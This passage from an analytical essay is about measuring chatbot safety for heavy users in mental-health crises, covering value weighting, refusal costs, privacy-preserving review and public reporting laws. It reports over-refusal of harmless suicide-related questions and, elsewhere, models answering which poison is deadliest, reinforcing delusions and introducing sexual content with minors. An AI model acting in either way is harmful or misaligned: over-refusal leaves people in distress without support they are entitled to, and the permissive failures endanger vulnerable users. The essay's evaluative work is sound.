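Choosing $q$ is as much an ethical decision as choosing the value weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no field that uses CVaR appears to have a universally accepted procedure for choosing it.

### Where the ranking flips

Suppose every light-user failure has the value weight $v_L$ and every heavy-user failure has $v_H$. B causes less weighted harm than A if

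$$20v_L+50v_H<10v_L+100v_H,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{v_H}{v_L}>\frac15.$$

B is therefore preferable unless a failure with a light user counts more than five times as much as one with a heavy user. Counting every failure equally is enough to favor B, without giving heavy use extra weight.

The weights would matter more if A were compared with a third model, C, which also halves the heavy users' failure rate but makes the light users' rate ten times as high. C would cause 100 failures among light users and 50 among heavy users.

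| Weight of a heavy-user failure (light-user failure = 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 25 | 105 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 30 | 110 |
| 1 | 110 | 70 | 150 |
| 1.8 | 190 | 110 | 190 |
| 5 | 510 | 270 | 350 |

C is better than A only if a heavy user's failure counts at least 1.8 times as much as a light user's. Under CVaR, C has the lower average if $q$ is below about 57%, and A does if $q$ is above that. Two reviewers who agree on all the facts could therefore reach opposite verdicts, so the provider should tell readers that its verdict depended on a value judgment.

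Severity can also reverse the choice between A and B. If B's ten extra failures were instructions for suicide, and the fifty it avoided were claims that users were unrecognized geniuses, a reviewer could reasonably judge each of the ten more than five times as bad and choose A.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

One objection to giving rare heavy-use interactions much weight is that people in crisis would be in danger even without chatbots. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), the suicide specialist Stacey Freedenthal cites a study finding that roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional within the previous week. Those deaths alone don't mean the professionals did anything wrong. About 720,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2023. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at the same rate as the world's population,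 around 2,000 of them would die each week even if every reply were perfect.

A count of deaths that followed a chat is therefore a poor measure of harm. The evaluator needs the harm that a bad reply adds:

$$\Delta=\Pr(\text{grave harm}\mid\text{bad reply})-\Pr(\text{grave harm}\mid\text{the alternative}).$$

The alternative is a better reply if the provider is choosing between models, and no chatbot if it is deciding whether to offer one at all. Nobody has good estimates of how much either alternative would change outcomes for suicidal users.

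The objection does little to strengthen the case for Model A, because the same people would be in crisis under either model. But it does affect the value weights. A person's high risk of suicide does not by itself justify a large one, because the weight should depend on how much a bad reply raises that risk.

### Whether heavy users also gain the most

A more serious objection is that the people who meet the most failures may also get the most help. The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested one called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among people who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric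 News, 2025).

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the average reductions among Therabot users as 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. Some of these people would probably have improved anyway, so only the difference from the waiting-list group is evidence of benefit. That comparison also can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of getting any attention.

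Other therapy chatbots have a decent short-term record. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent reductions in depressive symptoms but mixed results for anxiety. None of these findings is easy to apply to someone who exchanges 200 messages a week with a general chatbot. The Therabot researchers caution that generative AI can become dangerous in a crisis if clinicians don't oversee it.

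Evidence on companionship is less encouraging. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted an open model's internal activity to make five versions whose tone ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions improved people's mood more than the colder ones did immediately after a conversation, but had no detectable advantage for emotional or social health by the end of the month.

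Kirk and colleagues also looked for a possible early sign of dependency: people liking the chatbot less over time but growing sadder when conversations ended. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Comparing warm versions and emotional topics with cold versions and political topics, there was one extra person for every 11. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and its frequency among people in the general population who chat for a few minutes a day is little evidence of what happens to a suicidal person who talks all night. The trial also didn't randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot, so it can't rule out a benefit that all five versions shared.

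Zhang and colleagues found an indirect link between intense early use of Character.AI and lower well-being, but it was only 0.03 standard deviations. An average that small does not show serious harm, though it could still result from large gains and losses that cancel out.

People in crisis describe both benefits and harms from chatbots. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and sought emotional support from AI. Most were already in clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was to avoid burdening others. The benefits were broadly shared, but people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more reliance on chatbots, and more chatbot behavior that facilitated harm, than the rest. One person quoted in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) called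 a chatbot "a life-saving bridge when I couldn't access anything else". Speaking of Suicide mentions a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide.

These accounts have the same weaknesses as the case files of harm, but they are still good enough evidence that some heavy users benefit. A provider therefore shouldn't simply count it as a safety gain when heavy use disappears. If Model B has fewer failures because it drives lonely people away, the provider needs to find out what benefits those people lost.

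### The cost of refusing

The easiest way to reduce a chatbot's failures in crisis conversations is to have it avoid such conversations. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies design chatbots this way to limit their liability, and that a stock hotline message can harm people who have nowhere else to turn. They would have the chatbot ask directly about risk, stay supportive and work out a feasible next step with the user, while still urging emergency care when necessary. Several of them worked for Microsoft, which has a stake in looser liability rules, but their argument doesn't depend on that affiliation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) likewise warns that withdrawing from such a conversation may feel like abandonment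 and discourage people from seeking help.

A single refusal rate won't show that a model is too cautious with some questions and too permissive with others, as ChatGPT was in a 2025 study. In that study, 13 clinicians rated the riskiness of questions about suicide, and researchers put each question to three chatbots 100 times. Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) reports that Gemini generally declined even low-risk questions, while ChatGPT always answered a question about which poison is deadliest. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT was also reluctant to answer a low-risk question about online resources for people with suicidal thoughts.

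Newer models refuse far less often. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests about suicide and self-harm through the API and 0.45% of them on claude.ai. It responded appropriately in 60% of multi-turn conversations through the API and 94% on claude.ai, so the product's added instructions greatly improved its responses while causing a few extra refusals.

The choice between A and B can involve the same trade-off. Suppose that 40,000 of the platform's weekly conversations contain ordinary questions about distress, and that B refuses 0.45% of them while A refuses none. B then prevents 40 serious failures but makes 180 needless refusals. B is still the better model unless a needless refusal is more than 40/180, or about 22%, as bad as a serious failure.

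Hardly anyone has measured how bad a refusal is. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short term, which is slightly harmful, and 4.07 for the long term, which is about neutral. The sample was small, so these averages are only a rough guide.

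A polite referral isn't necessarily a success either. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that people can be expected to turn down a referral at first, but that current safety frameworks and laws don't specify what a chatbot should do next. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more acute people's problems were, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. Escalation may still be right for them, because someone may resist help that would save their life. Graders should therefore record what happens after the referral, and count conversations the model abandoned separately from ones it handled well.

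### Privacy and small samples

Monitoring heavy users closely means they bear most of the loss of privacy. If reviewers read 5,000 of the heavy users' 50,000 weekly conversations, a heavy user with five conversations has about a 41% chance that a stranger reads at least one of them that week. After four weeks the chance is 88%. If reviewers read 5,000 of the light users' 3.96 million conversations, a light user's chance is about 0.5% a week.

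People who know this may stop confiding. One bereaved woman told Speaking of Suicide that it had mattered to her to be able to say she was suicidal and "not have someone call the police". If users like her leave or stop disclosing such thoughts, the telemetry will record fewer crises, and the provider may mistake that for progress. Phang and colleagues reduced the intrusion by storing only the classifiers' categories, not the conversations. A provider that needs human readers can remove account details and limit how many of one person's chats the readers see, but that limit makes it harder to find harm that builds slowly.

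Small samples can also make a provider overreact. In 5,000 heavy-user conversations under each model, reviewers would find about 10 failures with A and 5 with B. But in about one comparison in eight, B would have at least as many failures as A by chance alone. A provider that switched models after every bad week would often be responding to noise.

A change in light users' failure rate is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that B had doubled it, an evaluator would need to read about 9 million of their conversations under each model, which is more than two weeks of all their traffic. No realistic review will read that many, but the evaluator doesn't need to detect a doubling. If the estimates for A and for heavy users are right, B has the lower total as long as light users meet fewer than 60 failures a week, so the evaluator only needs to rule out a sixfold rise.

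### The case for extra weight on the tail

People who favor extra weight for heavy use point out that some harms are permanent. A provider can fix an irritating refusal next week, but it can't undo a death. One of the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts of harm from a self-selected sample, four of which described deaths by suicide. Permanence is a strong reason to give deaths a very large weight, but it applies equally to the death of a light user.

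The people harmed are also often the least able to protect themselves. A programmer can run bad code and see that it fails, while someone with a delusion may trust a chatbot more because it agrees with them. This argument supports giving extra weight to vulnerable people, only some of whom are heavy users. It can even count against Model B. Suppose half of the failures among light users involve children in crisis, and the reviewer gives each of those a weight of 10 and every other failure a weight of 1. The average light-user failure has a weight of 5.5, and A narrowly wins with a weighted total of 155 against B's 160. Value weights should therefore depend on vulnerability and severity, not volume of use.

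Finally, providers may profit from heavy use. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accuses OpenAI of making engagement nearly its sole priority, though under a flat subscription the heaviest users may cost a company more than they pay. Even without bad motives, developers who train on users' first impressions will tend to overestimate how much people want warmth in the long run. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of the chatbot were 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The conflict of interest is a good reason for someone outside the company to help set the value weights, though it doesn't establish what the weights should be.

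### Fixing the decision in advance

The provider can settle most of these disputes before anyone sees the results.

1. Write down the decision rule, the value weights and who chose them. A workable combination is a ceiling for every group, followed by the lowest weighted total among the models that pass. Base the ceilings on how much harm is tolerable and not on the current model's rates. Decide as well what to do if the sample is too small to show whether a model passes.

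2. Report every stratum beside the total, with its interval, and put needless refusals and abandoned conversations in the same table. For B, "failures fell from 110 to 70" should never appear without "they rose from 10 to 20 among light users".

3. Publish the weight at which the ranking flips. A reader who thinks a light user's failure is twice as bad as a heavy user's can then see that B still wins, without redoing the analysis.

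4. State what evidence would reverse the decision. For B, this would be 60 or more failures a week among light users, a finding that those failures are over five times as severe, or signs that the improvement came from turning people away. The first condition is possible to check. The screening classifier described earlier would flag about 20,000 light-user conversations a week, and reviewers could expect to confirm about 16 failures among them. The upper 95% limit for a count of 16 is 26. If the screen catches at least half of all failures, the true number is then probably below 52.

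5. Set a date for the next review, and separate repairs from reversals. One confirmed reply that encourages suicide should lead to an immediate investigation and a fix. It should lead the provider to go back to Model A only if it pushes the evidence past a threshold fixed beforehand, because A would probably have produced more such replies.

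## Publishing results that outsiders can check

The provider of the fictional platform may have chosen Model B for good reasons, but regulators, researchers and users can't see the conversations it based that choice on. To check a published result, they need enough detail to redo the arithmetic and to see whose conversations the provider left out.

### What a checkable claim contains

For Model A, the provider could publish a statement like this one (the exclusions are invented too):

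> From June 1 to 7, the 10,000 people who had averaged at least 150 replies a week over the previous four weeks held 50,000 conversations that we could review. We drew 5,000 at random, a 1 in 10 chance for each, and two readers confirmed a serious failure in 10 of them. We therefore estimate that about 100 of the 50,000 conversations had a serious failure, with a 95% interval of 48 to 184. We also drew 5,000 of other users' 3,960,000 conversations, a 1 in 792 chance for each, and found no serious failures, which is consistent with up to about 2,400 among all of them. We could not review another 8,000 conversations with heavy users and 200,000 with others because they were temporary chats or the users had refused data use.

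A reader can multiply 10 by 10 to get 100, notice that the result for light users rules out very little, and ask about the missing 8,000. If a classifier had done the labelling, the provider would also have to publish, for each group, how many true and harmless cases people used to test it and how many it got wrong.

OpenAI's estimates of sensitive conversations from October 2025 make a useful test of this list.

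| What readers need | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Unit | Users and messages |
| Period | "A given week", without dates |
| Strata | No split by amount of use, age or language |
| Sampling chances | Nothing |
| Exclusions | Nothing |
| Classifier validation | An acknowledgement of false positives, but no error rates |
| Raw counts | None for live traffic |
| Intervals | None |

These gaps limit what anyone can conclude. If the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania came from 7 people in a sample of 10,000, the 95% interval would run from 0.03% to 0.14%. With 70 in 100,000, it would run from about 0.055% to 0.088%. OpenAI may have classified far more users than that, in which case the classifier's mistakes would matter much more than sampling error. The gaps don't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, since few providers have published anything comparable.

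OpenAI did give sample sizes for a separate comparison, in which clinicians rated replies to difficult conversations. OpenAI reports that the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on mental health (677 replies), 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm (630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (507). But readers can't calculate a confidence interval without knowing how many replies were undesired. If each model gave half of the 677 replies and 20% of GPT-4o's were undesired, the interval for the reduction would be 13% to 57%. If 60% were undesired instead, it would be 28% to 48%.

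The most serious gap for judging heavy use is that the results are not broken down by level of use. If heavy users had received a fifth of the undesired replies about mental health before the update, the 65% overall fall that OpenAI estimated could have come from an 81% fall for everyone else and no improvement for heavy users.

### Whom the telemetry leaves out

Williams and colleagues had to exclude temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and users who refuse to share their data, among others, from their study of ChatGPT traffic. Some of these exclusions probably make the measured failure rate too low. A teenager who shares a computer with a parent has good reason to use a temporary chat for the subject that matters most. Someone who deletes a conversation the next morning may remove it before an evaluator draws the sample.

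Other exclusions could have the opposite effect. Business accounts are probably used mostly for spreadsheets and code, so leaving them out should raise the measured rate. People who refuse to let their data be used may have more to hide, or may just be more careful with technology.

Traffic through the API can be very different from ordinary chatbot use. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, describes one case in an essay republished as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. A customer had built a text-based role-playing game on OpenAI's model, and one analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. Some involved children, and sometimes the model had introduced the sexual content. A failure rate for ChatGPT would not include products like this. The company running the app usually holds the user accounts, so the model's provider may be unable to tell whether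 10,000 messages came from one person or 5,000.

Several of the studies described earlier analyzed only English conversations, which is a growing problem. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI as saying that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The data also puts some users in the wrong age group. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. An evaluator would count a fifteen-year-old with a false birth date as an adult and could not measure a logged-out user's total use.

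A short formula shows how much the exclusions could matter. Let $c$ be the share of conversations that the evaluator can review, $r$ their failure rate, and $k$ the failure rate of the excluded conversations divided by $r$. The rate for all conversations is then

$$r\,[\,c+(1-c)\,k\,].$$

If the evaluator can review only a share $c = 80\%$ of conversations, and the rest fail $k = 5$ times as often, the true failure rate is 1.8 times the published one. Measuring $k$ requires reading excluded conversations, but the provider can usually count them without reading any, separately for heavy and light users. Publishing $c$ would let readers try their own values of $k$.

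### Linking one person's conversations

Evaluators need to link a person's chats to count people or to find harm that builds up across chats, but linked chats are much more revealing than separate ones. Someone may mention her town on Monday, her employer on Wednesday and her overdose on Friday. Removing her name from each chat won't make the set anonymous. Researchers therefore often remove the links, as Williams and colleagues did by deleting account identifiers.

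A provider can keep some of the benefit with less loss of privacy. It can replace each account with a random code that works only for the four weeks of a review, then destroy the key. Software can use the code to calculate each person's stratum and number of flagged replies, and pass on only those two values. Human readers would see linked text only where the flags suggest harm across several chats. They would also read linked text from a small random set of people without flags, to find what the software missed.

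The provider could also ask 1,000 randomly chosen heavy users to let independent researchers read a month of their chats. Many would refuse, and those in the worst state might be the most likely to refuse. But the provider already knows how much the refusers use the chatbot and at what hours, so it could at least check whether their usage resembles that of the people who agreed.

Published counts can also expose people, especially in small groups. If a report lists one failure among 14-year-olds in a particular country, a classmate may guess who it was. Merging small groups reduces this risk, as does differential privacy, which adds random noise to a count so that readers can't tell whether any one person is in it. If the evaluator counts people, the standard noise at a common setting ($\varepsilon=1$) has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A design weight of 10 scales that to 14 on the estimate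 of 100, which raises the standard error only from 32 to 35. For light users, with a weight of 792, the same noise would add an error of about 1,100, so the provider would do better to publish only an upper limit.

### What outsiders can do without private logs

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this by having three GPT-5 models write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then comparing the failure rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic. They report that the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

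These results are better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but some errors were much larger than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior involving tool use and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

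Replaying WildChat conversations is probably also a poor test of companion use. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about 67% of those that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had two user messages or fewer. A replay adds one reply to an existing conversation, so it can't show how a model treats someone after 300 messages of growing attachment unless the collection contains such a conversation. Users also had a reason not to confide in the chatbot, because they had agreed to let strangers read their chats.

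The sample is also small for the most serious failures. At GPT-5.4's live rates, 100,000 replies would contain about four self-harm failures and five that reinforce delusions or mania, too few to detect a doubling reliably. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies using only 10,000 WildChat prompts each. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model invents facts. That seems likely, since even at GPT-5.4's relatively high rate, 10,000 replies would include only about three emotional reliance failures.

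Staged conversations can fill some of this gap. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published tests of 77 model variants in over 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often the models do this in real use. The conversations also averaged only about 20 messages.

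OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which most outsiders don't get. Together with Google DeepMind, they also gave it access to compare their consumer apps with the API. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the API. This conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's own results, in which Claude did much better on claude.ai. The difference suggests that the benefit of a product's added instructions varies a lot. Transluce released its transcripts, a dataset on real mental health use and a template of its agreements with the companies, so readers can check the grading and the conditions attached to the access.

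Researchers with no special access can open accounts and test a product themselves. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers. The assessment included Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts. OpenAI could settle its dispute with the testers by publishing how long real alerts take and how many it fails to send.

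Surveys reach people whatever their privacy settings. In the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, 49% of daily users in the US said they had developed a close relationship with a chatbot, at least twice the share among less frequent users. A survey can show that attachment is more common among heavy users without any logs, but it can't show what the chatbot wrote.

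Donated logs do show that, but apart from the selection described earlier, they lack context. Of the 19 users in the delusion study, only four gave any demographic information, and the researchers could not establish which model nine of them had used. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They ask for borderline cases as well as confirmed harm, which would let researchers look for differences between conversations that ended badly and similar ones that didn't. Calculating rates from these records would also require companies to report how many people used the chatbot in the same way.

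### Adler's call for evidence

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. OpenAI published its estimates of sensitive conversations on October 27. The next day, Adler replied in The New York Times that the company should prove it had mitigated the problems. He asked for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety topics.

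Adler's main complaint about the October figures, quoted by Deepfake Watch, was that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Without earlier rates, outsiders could not tell whether crises on ChatGPT were becoming more or less common. According to Raicu, Adler had also warned that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them.

OpenAI has answered part of this. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the October estimates, compares the August and October models on test conversations rather than real ones. In February 2026 OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify, but it gave no new prevalence figures. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed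 experts, that covers both everyday mental health conversations and emergencies. Outsiders can run it on any model, which makes OpenAI's scores easier to check, but it doesn't measure how often anything happens in real use.

The replay study of June 2026, which gives live failure rates for successive models, comes closest to what Adler wanted. OpenAI published the sharp rise in emotional reliance failures under GPT-5.4 although it reflects badly on the company, so Adler's warning about selective disclosure doesn't always hold. Still, the study covers only the "Thinking" models, counts replies instead of people and has no separate figures for heavy users. The averages for teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* don't show heavy users separately either. A quarterly report that used the same definitions each time would be more useful than another benchmark.

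### What the law makes companies report

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, comes closest to requiring a public count. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on July 1, 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office then publishes the data. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, which could include general chatbots.

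A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 500 of the platform's weekly conversations with heavy users show signs of crisis, and Model A refers the user to help in 300 of them and Model B in 450. B would have 50% more referrals and might look more dangerous, even though it missed fewer crises. The count is also the same whether one person gets 100 referrals or 100 people get one each.

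| Rule | What companies must count or report | Would it reveal a problem confined to heavy users? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Crisis referrals per year, and protocols | No, because it covers neither failures nor separate people |
| New York's AI companion law | No counts; operators need a protocol for suicidal thoughts and must remind users that they are talking to a machine | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Answers to the agency's questions, including how companies monitor harm | Perhaps to the agency, but not to the public unless it publishes the details |
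| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | It could reveal individual cases, but not how common they are |
| EU Digital Services Act | Data that approved researchers request from very large platforms and search engines | Yes, if the service is covered and the data distinguish users |

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sent its orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. State investigators can also demand internal records. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of users' safety. Federal orders or state subpoenas could produce figures by level of use, but only if officials ask for them.

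The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health that an AI system directly or indirectly caused, to the European Commission's AI Office. Like the case files, these reports lack a denominator. A company must also learn of an incident before it can report it, and Sophie Rottenberg's chat log came to light only months after her death.

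Lawmakers could get much better information from data that companies already need. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during continuous use, and California requires one for users the operator knows are minors. To comply, a company has to detect when someone reaches three hours. It could report how many different people did so in a year and how many of them received a crisis referral. These figures would show the size of the heavy-use group and how much distress the company detects in it. Someone would still have to read a random sample of these users' conversations to find out how the chatbot treated them.
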